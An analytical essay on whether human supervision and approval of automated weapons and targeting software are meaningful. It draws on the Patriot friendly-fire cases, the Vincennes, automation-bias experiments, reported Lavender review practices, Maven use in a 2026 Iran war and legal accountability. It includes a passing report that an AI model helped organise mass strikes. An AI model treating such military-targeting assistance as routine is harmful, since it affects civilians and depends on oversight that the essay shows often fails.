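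The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the causes found by the British board of inquiry. The computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad because programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

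The crew therefore had almost nothing to check the symbol against. The board estimated that they had about one minute to decide, and thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than 10 seconds. If Hawley is right, the crew hardly had time to ask anyone about the aircraft, whereas a minute would have let them watch it turn.

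According to the board, the crew launched the interceptor, so they may have wrongly approved the attack rather than failed to veto it. To prevent the attack in either mode, they would have had to doubt the same symbol. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

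### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had Patriot batteries keep their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This gave people a second chance to check each target, but the procedure contributed to another death ten days later.

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying over central Iraq on their way back to their aircraft carrier. One battery reported an Iraqi missile, and the battalion's command centre accepted the report. Seconds later a second battery detected what seemed to be the same missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. Central Command found that these reports made everyone "increasingly confident", according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

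The officer directing the battle from the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare to fire, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired by itself, and the attack killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Central Command, however, reported that the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

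The accounts also differ on what the radars detected. Central Command concluded that the crews mistook White's jet for a missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference and writes that there was no missile. The interceptor, which has its own seeker, found the jet when it reached the area.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television report based partly on unnamed sources, describes what the second battery's crew saw. The symbol was highly credible, and the computer showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at the crew's own position. The crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked. The screen then showed that the target had been destroyed.

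Agreement between the two batteries and the command centre was weaker evidence than it seemed. If three observers each have a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand. If the same interference or aircraft misleads all of them, that chance may still be one in ten.

A third battery, about 100 miles to the south, saw the other F/A-18's symbol change to that of a missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they had more time and waited to examine the flight data. The jet survived. None of the battalion's electronic recorders was working, so investigators could not fully reconstruct these events.

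### Why the crews trusted the screen

British investigators wrote that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the Army's inquiry criticised training that consisted of "rote drills". Earlier tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operators' training did not cover this.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, found another reason why trust in Patriot's computers was misplaced. There were far more coalition flights than Iraqi missiles, so even if the computers rarely mistook an aircraft for a missile, they could be wrong in many of the cases in which they recommended firing. Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose the computers recognised every real missile and mistook one flight in 10,000 for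 a missile. They would raise about four false alarms along with the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false. At one flight in 1,000, there would be 41 false alarms, more than four-fifths of the total.

Of the 11 actual engagements, nine were against missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 percent. That rate covers only the alarms that led to a launch. Riggs reported that crews had seen hundreds of false missile tracks.

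### What changed afterwards

After White's death the Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again during that phase of the war. Hawley points out that the Iraqis launched no more ballistic missiles for the Patriots to stop, and that asking for permission to fire at such missiles often takes too long. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

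The Army also revised its software and training. It taught crews how to query the computer's classification of an object, and it tested a larger command post because two people in a van could no longer manage these decisions. Hawley reports that in that test, in 2006, crews still shot down friendly aircraft far too often in simulated engagements. Ten years later he wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. Training had improved but was not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before mastering this one.

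The British also recommended fixes to the aircraft, including a cockpit warning for every kind of identification failure and a check with a controller after take-off. These measures may help more than a better supervisor could, because they prevent the false alarm.

### Watching compared with doing

The Patriot crews were awake and watching their screens, but experiments suggest that many supervisors will not stay that attentive for long. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied the problem for the Royal Air Force, which was concerned that radar operators were missing submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer that moved one step a second around a blank dial and press a key whenever it jumped two steps, which it did 12 times in each half-hour. They missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half-hour and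 26 to 28 percent in each of the next three.

Rare events are easier to miss. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for a tool. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. A weapon's serious errors are probably much rarer than that, so a supervisor might miss an even larger share of them, although an alarm that draws attention to each target would help.

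Watching an automated system also makes it harder to take over from it. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. Some did the task by hand, and others left part or all of it to the program. When the program failed, people who had relied on it took longer to decide what to do. They had seen the relevant information but understood it less well, probably because they received it passively. The loss was smaller for people who had kept more control.

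A second experiment, reported by Endsley and David Kaber (1999) in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, examined the parts of a task separately. Thirty people did a simulated control task in which the automation failed several times. Letting the computer carry out the actions improved performance while everything worked, but made recovery worse after a failure. An on-the-loop weapon is automated in the same way, since the computer does the firing.

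The research supports the general claim that people who monitor automation recover more slowly, but it can't be used to predict how many seconds a Patriot officer would lose. The participants in the two experiments were not trained crews defending their own lives. The findings are also less uniform than those experiments suggest, as *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the few systematic studies of how the degree of automation affects people as giving "somewhat mixed results".

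### How many machines one person can supervise

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can handle the "fan-out". A common formula is:

N = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work usefully without attention, and interaction time is how long an operator must then attend to it. If a drone can be left for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one person can handle seven drones (60 ÷ 10 + 1), because the first can be left alone for the 60 seconds it takes to attend to the other six. If a drone can be left for only 5 seconds, the same formula gives 1.5, so in practice one person can handle only one drone.

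The formula follows from a definition in Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004), which divides the total time a robot is active by the interaction time. A drone that keeps working while the operator instructs it is active for the neglect time plus the interaction time, and dividing that by the interaction time gives the extra 1. If the drone has to stop and wait for instructions, there is no extra 1.

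According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), performance levelled off at about eight robots in tests with simulated search robots. The number is lower for harder tasks. *Plan or not* (2014) measured a fan-out (the number of robots one operator can handle) of 2.30 for rescue robots that could plan and 1.66 for those that couldn't.

Even for searching, the formula tends to give too high a number. Olsen and Wood first estimated neglect time by letting a robot run until it failed. This gave much longer times than people allowed in practice, because users stepped in early to prevent trouble or did not trust the robot. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In its experiment, the two most common models both overestimated how many robots people could handle. The real number fell further below the maximum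 as the gap between the robot's ability and the operator's estimate widened.

Interaction time also grows with the number of machines, because the operator has to choose which one to attend to and remember what it was doing. If each additional drone adds one second to the 10 seconds of attention that every drone needs, the limit in the first example falls from seven drones to five.

A more basic difficulty with weapons is deciding what "neglect" should mean. A drone may be able to search a valley alone for an hour, but if it attacks five seconds after selecting a target, a supervisor who wants to check every attack can leave it unattended for only five seconds. Even one such drone may be too many, because a supervisor who needs 10 seconds to judge the target will finish after the attack.

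The formula also assumes that machines need attention one at a time. Suppose each drone selects a target at random times, about once every 10 minutes, and the supervisor needs 10 seconds to judge each target. With a neglect time of 600 seconds, the formula allows 61 drones. The table shows how often another drone would select a target before the supervisor had finished judging the first target.

| Drones | Average time between selections | Chance of an overlap |
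|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 s | 2% |
| 7 | 86 s | 10% |
| 20 | 30 s | 27% |
| 50 | 12 s | 56% |

In a search, an overlap leaves a robot idle for a few seconds, but with weapons that attack unless someone stops them, it can mean that nobody checks the second target. Real target selections would probably cluster more than this, because several drones may find the same column of vehicles at once.

The formula doesn't apply to some swarms, because the operator directs them as a group. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments*, an online study in which users steered large swarms of simple robots, found some tasks in which performance did not level off as the number of robots grew. One person might therefore be able to move fifty armed drones to another valley or call off all their attacks, but still couldn't judge fifty separate targets.

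### Where supervision can work

Defenders of on-the-loop weapons can accept all this and still argue that supervision works when there are few targets, the setting is bounded, one action halts the whole weapon, and the crew has learned to doubt the weapon. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

The fan-out experiments support keeping the number of targets small, though they mostly concern searching rather than attacking. But the Patriot had few real targets in 2003 and still killed three friendly airmen. The number of other objects the computer might mistake for a target also matters. A few targets in an empty sky are much easier to supervise than nine missiles among 41,000 flights. When many missiles arrive together, even Hawley accepts nearly autonomous fire.

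The best evidence for limiting a weapon's settings in advance is the Tornado inquiry, which concluded that the computer's criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Cove recommends the Aegis crews' practice of setting limits in advance as a model for other autonomous weapons. Such limits make errors less likely, so the supervisor has fewer to catch, but setting them well depends on knowing what weapons the enemy has.

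Halting the whole weapon worked with the Patriot while its launchers stayed on standby. But an officer then switched them back on without realising that this would start an attack. A safer design would require a separate order to fire after any halt. A swarm also needs a working radio link to receive the command to stop. Designers could make the drones break off whenever they lose the signal, but an enemy could then stop them by jamming it, which autonomy was supposed to prevent.

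The case for training crews to doubt rests largely on two episodes that Riggs reported. In the first, the battery waited and spared the second F/A-18. The next day, the crew involved in White's death saw fifteen missile symbols at once while out of contact with the command centre. They had authority to fire but held back because they did not trust the computer. Riggs's sources believed the symbols were friendly aircraft. These crews had strong recent reasons for doubt, and the same attitude is harder to produce in a classroom.

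The soldiers who most need such training may not realise they need it. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, most of whom ranked eight problems by how much they could harm a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked first, with an average score of 6.9 out of 8. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, ranked second to last, with 3.0. The system's technical specialists were more worried about automation bias than the other soldiers were, but the groups were too small to compare firmly. Hawley considers an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". Human Rights Watch treats some supervised weapons as fully autonomous for a similar reason.

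Doubt can also delay the response to a real attack. On 20 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down the first Iraqi missile fired at Kuwait, which threatened an area holding 4,000 soldiers. One of the battery's crew told Riggs's team that he had wondered at first whether the missile was real. Crews need a quick way to check, such as a display that shows an object's speed next to its symbol instead of behind a tab.

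## Whether a person who approves a target has made the decision

An operator who has to approve every attack can't let one through by not paying attention, as a supervisor who can only veto attacks might. But requiring approval protects people only if the operator would refuse a wrong target. If the operator approves whatever the computer suggests, the computer has in effect chosen the targets.

### How approval becomes a formality

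Trust is one cause, because an officer who has watched a program get hundreds of targets right has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Human Rights Watch quoted Peter Singer as saying that few operators of the land-based Phalanx would challenge "what they view as the better judgment of the machine".

Large numbers of targets can have the same effect on an officer who distrusts the program. In an eight-hour shift, the officer can spend 48 minutes on each target if there are 10, but less than a minute on each if there are 500.

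An officer may also have nothing to check the target against. If the screen shows only a name and a score, the officer can't tell, even with more time, that the program has confused two people with the same name. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado similarly had little information besides the computer's symbol.

An army can't prove that its officers are really deciding by showing that they reject some targets. Review lowers the share of approved targets that are wrong only if officers reject wrong targets at a higher rate than right ones. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. If an officer approves them all, 10 percent of the approved targets are wrong. If the officer rejects one in five at random, about 80 wrong targets and 720 right ones remain, so the share is still about 10 percent. An officer with good evidence might reject 60 of the wrong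 targets and 90 of the right ones, leaving 40 errors among 850 approved targets, or just under 5 percent.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes, which used the Aegis air defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes and found that they often agreed but conflicted on some important points, including the aircraft's identification signal and altitude. The table lists the main differences.

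| | What the data showed | What members of the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | Only a code of the type that civilian aircraft send | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to about 12,950 feet at launch | Descending, to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed at launch | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Route | Inside the civilian airway, a few miles from its centre | Off the usual line and moving into an attack position |

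The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. An operator labelled the Airbus "unknown, assumed enemy". The sailor responsible for identification then saw a military code on a separate indicator and announced an F-14. He had pointed the indicator at the Airbus as it left the airport, but for almost 90 seconds he didn't move it by hand, as he needed to do to follow the aircraft. Investigators thought the indicator had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

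One officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge this. When the aircraft was less than 28 km away, another sailor began reporting over the ship's internal circuit that it was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the report on without checking the display in front of him, and testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. The large screens that Rogers was watching could not show altitude.

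Rogers gave the order to fire. He had told the admiral in charge of US forces in the Gulf that he intended to fire when the aircraft was about 37 km away, and the admiral agreed but told him to warn it first. Rogers chose to wait when the aircraft reached that distance. He had learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he decided to fire, but the head of US Central Command estimated that he really had less than a minute to decide. Rogers turned the firing key, and two SM-2 missiles hit the Airbus about 15 km from the ship.

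Human Rights Watch wrote in two footnotes to its 2012 report that the Phalanx gun "was involved" in this attack. The investigation contradicts this. It found that one of the ship's two Phalanx guns was out of order and the other was in automatic mode with a "hold fire" setting on. The case is therefore poor evidence about guns that fire by themselves.

The USS Vincennes's shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 is a poor example of a person rubber-stamping a computer's choice. Captain Rogers weighed several pieces of information and delayed once, so he made a decision in any ordinary sense, but much of what his crew told him was false. The investigators concluded that he might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. Navy medical specialists suggested that sailors under stress, once convinced that they faced an F-14, had unconsciously distorted the evidence to fit that belief.

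Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. It displayed facts from which a calm reader might have worked out that the aircraft was an airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) overstates what Aegis could do when it says that the system correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its answer.

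The explanation for the false descent is also in doubt. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* reports that the computer had changed the Airbus's track number and given the old number to a US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about the old number, the answer he received accurately described the jet. The 1988 investigators instead thought that the sailor might have misread his display or confused range with altitude. If the later account is right, the computer system's design contributed more to the deaths than the 1988 findings suggest.

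Too much trust in the machine did play a part, but on another ship, the frigate Sides, about 33 km away. Its captain concluded that the aircraft was an airliner, and he was the person best placed to contradict Rogers's crew. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he did not pass his assessment on to Rogers because he assumed that Aegis was giving the Vincennes a better picture than his own.

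### What experiments have measured

Researchers distinguish two errors that come from automation bias. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice, for example by approving a wrong target that it recommended.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students carry out a simulated flying task with gauges that were always accurate. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it missed the event about 41 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent for those without the aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, they followed it about 65 percent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it. Giving people independent information therefore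 doesn't ensure that they check it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to targeting. They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Each person did five practice rounds and ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at each partly hidden aircraft. In most test rounds, an AI program or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer.

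People who knew least about AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 percent for people with moderate knowledge and experience and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence among people who know a little. If they are right, a short introductory course might make an officer more likely to defer to AI.

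However, the advice was often right, so changing an answer was not always an error. The participants were also bad at the task. In practice they identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, or 53 percent, when guessing would have given 50 percent, so following the advice was unlikely to make them less accurate.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people aged 25 or younger from the earlier survey who had attended university. The cadets changed their answers in 6.5 percent of cases, and the civilians in 11.6 percent. The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5 percent) than when it was still in training (4.6 percent), while the civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both (11.7 and 11.4 percent).

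The study concludes that cadets are less prone to automation bias and suggests that military education may be the reason. Part of the difference may reflect skill, since the cadets identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly and the civilians 52 percent. People who are good at a task have better reason to keep their own answers. Skill doesn't as easily explain why the cadets responded to the adviser's testing and the civilians did not, so that result is stronger evidence of good judgment about when to trust a machine.

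In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9 percent of 1,592 trials. That total may include every easy round with AI advice, right or wrong, since the expected number of such rounds is about 1,560 (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9). If so, the advice was wrong in only about half of the trials, and the civilians followed wrong advice roughly 18 percent of the time they received it.

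Both aircraft experiments may underestimate how often an officer would defer to a targeting program. Participants recorded their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a list of targets sees the program's answer first. The cadets were also volunteers answering a survey, not tired officers with hundreds of targets to review.

More accurate software may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. An army that improves its program from 90 to 99 percent accuracy will get far fewer wrong suggestions, but its officers may catch a smaller share of them. The improvement could still save lives overall, though less of the safety would come from the officers' approval.

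### Lavender

The best-known allegation that approval became a formality comes from Abraham (2024), writing in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. *‘Lavender’* reported that the Israeli army had used a program of that name in Gaza to mark suspected militants and their homes for possible air strikes. The program reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. According to Fortune (2024), the army had previously allowed such assassinations only after a thorough assessment had found the target to be a senior Hamas operative.

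One source told Abraham that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp". According to an extract in Longreads (2024), they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. The army reportedly did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or to check thoroughly why the program had chosen someone. Common Dreams quotes another passage, in which a source called B. describes a check of "just a few seconds".

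The Israeli military disputes this account. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it says that the computer's data are only advisory and that people make the key decisions. In a statement to the Guardian, it denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants, described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

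The two sides agree that analysts used a computer system that combined information about suspected militants, and that people approved the strikes. *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book, describes people as a bottleneck both in finding targets and in approving them. Abraham identified its author, an officer using the pen name Brigadier General Y.S., as the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit. The book shows that a senior officer wanted to speed up approval, but not how officers reviewed targets two years later.

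The most serious claims, including the 20 seconds spent on each target, the number of people marked and an error rate of about 10 percent, rest on anonymous testimony. The Conversation notes that Abraham relied on six unnamed intelligence sources and that the Guardian's report drew on the same ones, so it does not independently confirm Abraham's. The sources had direct knowledge, and soldiers who describe their own side's secret operations often have good reason to stay anonymous. But outsiders can't tell whether 20 seconds was usual throughout the army or only in some units for a few weeks.

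Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. Both explanations could be true. A commander could decide that a certain score was good enough, and officers could then spend a few seconds on each person who scored above it. The commander would have decided on the policy, but nobody would have decided whether to target the particular person.

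If the reported figures are right, the number of names helps explain why the reviews were short. One officer working eight-hour shifts could review 37,000 names in about 26 days at 20 seconds each. At 10 minutes each, the same work would take 771 days, or about 39 days for a team of 20.

Checking the target's sex would also miss most of the mistakes described. The program reportedly marked people who had the same name as a Hamas member or had inherited a militant's phone, and the check could catch such a mistake only if the person marked was a woman.

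### Targeting in the 2026 Iran war

The United States used targeting software on a large scale in its 2026 war with Iran. The main program was the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and uses AI to help find targets. Kahn and colleagues, citing press reports, write that US Central Command used it extensively to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and that it helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short time.

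The 1,000 attacks that Claude reportedly helped to organise in the first 24 hours amount to one every 86 seconds. Officers may have spent longer than that on each, because many teams could have worked at once and planners could have examined fixed sites such as air bases long before the war. There seem to be no public figures for how long reviewers took, how many targets they rejected or how many of the program's suggestions were wrong, so nobody outside the armed forces can say whether approval in Iran was careful or a formality.

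Before the war, 20 people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Each person therefore handled about 100 times as much, which gives some idea of how much work each person may have had during the war. Many of the 2,000 were support staff who never approved a target, but some of them might have noticed that a building on the target list had become a clinic.

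### Why most definitions leave this software out

Lavender and Maven are decision-support systems, which propose targets or actions to a person but do not fire. Most definitions of an autonomous weapon exclude them because a person still approves each target, and often another person drops the bomb. Just Security points out that AI in the Iran war was already advising on or automating steps before and after a weapon fires, which challenges definitions that focus on the weapon.

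The definitions can give strange results. A commander might study a valley for an hour and then send in a drone that may attack only rocket launchers there. That drone counts as an autonomous weapon, but an officer who approves a bombing after 20 seconds is using an ordinary weapon with a human in the loop, even if the commander thought much harder about the people who might die.

Rules on automation bias have the same gap. The UN experts' 2025 draft on autonomous weapons would have told states to reduce this bias as far as possible, but the draft did not cover software that only advises. The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy does cover such software, and it calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024, but it isn't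 legally binding.

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger of military AI is people relying on it too much, rather than autonomy itself. This is a good reason to regulate decision-support systems but a weaker reason to worry less about autonomous weapons, because an army that removes the person who approves attacks loses even the chance that someone will object.

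### Making approval a real decision

Supporters of human-in-the-loop weapons can reply that careless approval shows only that armies should organise the review of targets better. It could help to set a minimum time for each review, require written reasons, check each target against separate evidence, and limit how many targets one officer may review, though all of these measures slow targeting down.

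The table adds the measures one at a time, starting with an officer who spends 20 seconds on each target. The figures are invented. They assume a minimum review of 10 minutes, 2 minutes to write down reasons, 8 minutes to check another source, and a limit of 20 targets per eight-hour shift.

| Measures in force | Targets per officer per hour | Officers needed to review 180 an hour |
|---|---|---|
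| None | 180 | 1 |
| Minimum review time | 6 | 30 |
| Written reasons as well | 5 | 36 |
| Separate evidence as well | 3 | 60 |
| Limit per shift as well | 2.5 | 72 |

A minimum review time is the easiest measure to enforce, because the software can keep the "approve" button locked until the time is up. But it can't make an officer think, and an officer with nothing to examine will just wait. It is also the most burdensome measure in this example, because it raises the number of officers needed from 1 to 30.

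Written reasons give a later investigator something to examine, and an officer who has to explain a choice may notice that the explanation is weak. Officers in a hurry would probably paste in standard phrases, but that would be harder if they had to name the evidence against approving the target as well as the evidence for it. Letting the program write the explanation would not help much, since Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

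Separate evidence matters most, because the officer can't find an error in the program's data without information from another source. A second screen showing the same phone record doesn't help, but a recent drone video might show that a family now lives in the house. Getting this evidence can also cause the longest delays. If no drone is nearby, the officer may have to wait an hour, and the target may leave.

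People also have to look at the evidence, which the students in the 1999 experiment often failed to do. An army could require officers to record their own judgment from the raw intelligence before they see the program's answer. That would be slow for a long list, so the rule might apply only to homes and other places where civilians are likely to be. After the loss of Flight 655, Crowe made a related recommendation that an officer confirm important reports, such as a change in altitude, particularly when the captain was about to fire. Such a check might have taken only seconds, because the correct altitude was already on the adviser's display.

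Limiting how many targets an officer may review addresses the pressure to hurry that makes the other measures fail. An officer who may review only 20 targets in a shift gains nothing by rushing. But urgent targets may have to wait until the next shift unless the army trains more reviewers, and it may be tempted to fill those posts with people who know less about the area.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recommend a combination of training, design and organisational procedures. An army could also test whether these measures work. Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage to see whether screeners notice them. A targeting program could likewise put known errors into an officer's list of targets, and block any attack on them after the officer had answered. If officers approved most of these errors, their commander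 would know that the reviews were a formality. If one target in 50 were planted, the officers' workload would rise by only about 2 percent.

A ship's crew with eight seconds to stop a missile has no time for a 20-minute review, so it has to make its decisions beforehand. A rocket launcher that will drive away in five minutes is a harder case, because it would be gone before the review ended. An army could allow a faster review for targets that are about to attack someone, provided that officers record the reason and a superior later checks how often they use the exception.

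Most of the Lavender strikes that Abraham's sources described do not fit that exception. The targets were suspected militants, many of whom were at home with their families and unlikely to be about to fire a rocket. If officers had only 20 seconds for each target, it was mainly because the army had put so many people on its list.

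## Who answers for an unlawful attack under each category

When a strike unlawfully kills civilians, investigators can start with the officer who approved the target, even if the approval took only 20 seconds. If the weapon chose the target by itself, they have to start with people who may never have seen the target. In 2012 Human Rights Watch gave this as one reason to ban such weapons, arguing that keeping people in the loop would make it easier to identify an individual to hold accountable. Proving that the individual committed a war crime is harder, because it depends heavily on what the accused knew and intended.

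### The responsibility gap

The term "responsibility gap" comes from a philosophical argument about machines that learn. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the maker passes control to the user through the operating manual. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but the maker is to blame if the candle explodes.

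Machines that keep learning while in use don't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagined a vehicle on Mars that films the ground, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. It then drives into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it gathered after landing. Neither could have predicted the decision, so Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame either.

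Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) raised the problem for weapons. Sparrow imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If the aircraft acts for its own reasons, its programmers could not have foreseen the choice and its commander did not make it. Punishing the aircraft would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people took seriously. Sparrow compared such robots to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to bear the blame.

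He also argued that an army fights justly only if someone can answer for each death, because killing people without accepting responsibility treats them like vermin. An army that used his imagined aircraft would wrong its victims by blaming nobody, or wrong an officer by blaming them for an attack they could not control.

Both philosophers had in mind machines more independent than most current weapons. Sparrow accepted that a commander who uses existing autonomous weapons is in much the same position as one who fires long-range artillery, knowing that a shell may land off target. An army can also stop a weapon's software from learning once testers have approved it, which removes much of Matthias's difficulty. But he pointed out that nobody can read what a neural network has learned. Engineers have to infer it from tests, so a network that no longer changes may still surprise them.

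Human Rights Watch applied the argument more widely than Sparrow did, because it also counts poorly supervised weapons as fully autonomous. If a poorly supervised drone is simple, it may be quite predictable, and the commander who launches it then has a good deal of control over the result.

### Commander, programmer, manufacturer and robot

*Losing Humanity* considered four candidates for blame and rejected each. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), also written with the Harvard clinic, examined the law in more detail.

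The commander is the most obvious person to hold responsible. A war crime requires a guilty state of mind as well as a forbidden act. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, the accused must normally have meant to cause the harm or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. Other international tribunals have also accepted recklessness. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) quotes the Red Cross's account of a reckless person as someone who is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. Ordinary carelessness meets neither standard.

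Prosecutors could also use command responsibility, which makes superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. They have to show that the superior had effective control over the subordinates and knew, or had reason to know, about the crimes. Human Rights Watch found four obstacles to applying this to robots:

- A robot has no guilty mind, so it commits no crime that the commander could have prevented.
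- The commander may have no warning of what the robot will do.
- Nobody can punish a robot.
- The commander may be unable to stop a robot that acts too fast or has lost its radio link.

The lack of an underlying crime is the hardest of these obstacles to overcome without changing the law. The others depend on the weapon and the circumstances. Human Rights Watch asked whether an unlawful attack by one robot would count as a warning about every robot with the same software. It probably should, since identical software is likely to repeat the error.

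Responsibility is simpler to assign when a commander recklessly deploys a weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians. In 2012 Human Rights Watch thought command responsibility would probably apply, but by 2015 it had concluded that, strictly speaking, the doctrine could never apply to a robot. Crootof thinks prosecutors could charge the commander directly with a war crime, without having to treat the robot as a subordinate.

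A programmer who deliberately wrote software to attack civilians would also be guilty. But most programmers want the weapon to work properly, and large programs have many authors, perhaps none of whom understands the whole program.

Victims might instead sue the manufacturer under product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm from defective products. They would first need money, expert witnesses and access to a foreign court. In the United States, they would also face several immunities. The government is generally immune from claims about its policy choices, combat and events abroad. The manufacturer is also immune if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the manufacturer did not hide a danger it knew about. Even without these immunities, a civilian's death would not prove that the weapon was defective, because a weapon that works as designed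 may cause civilian deaths that the law of war allows.

Courts try human beings, not robots, and punishment would not deter a machine that feels no fear. Destroying the robot or changing its software would probably not satisfy the victims either.

The argument is convincing about war crimes but gives too little weight to lesser offences. The 2015 text treats negligence mainly as a matter for civil courts. Many armed forces can also court-martial soldiers who neglect their duties or cause a death through serious carelessness, without proving that they meant to harm civilians. A commander who sent an untested drone over a busy road might face such a charge. But these courts usually belong to the armed forces that carried out the attack, which may prefer not to prosecute.

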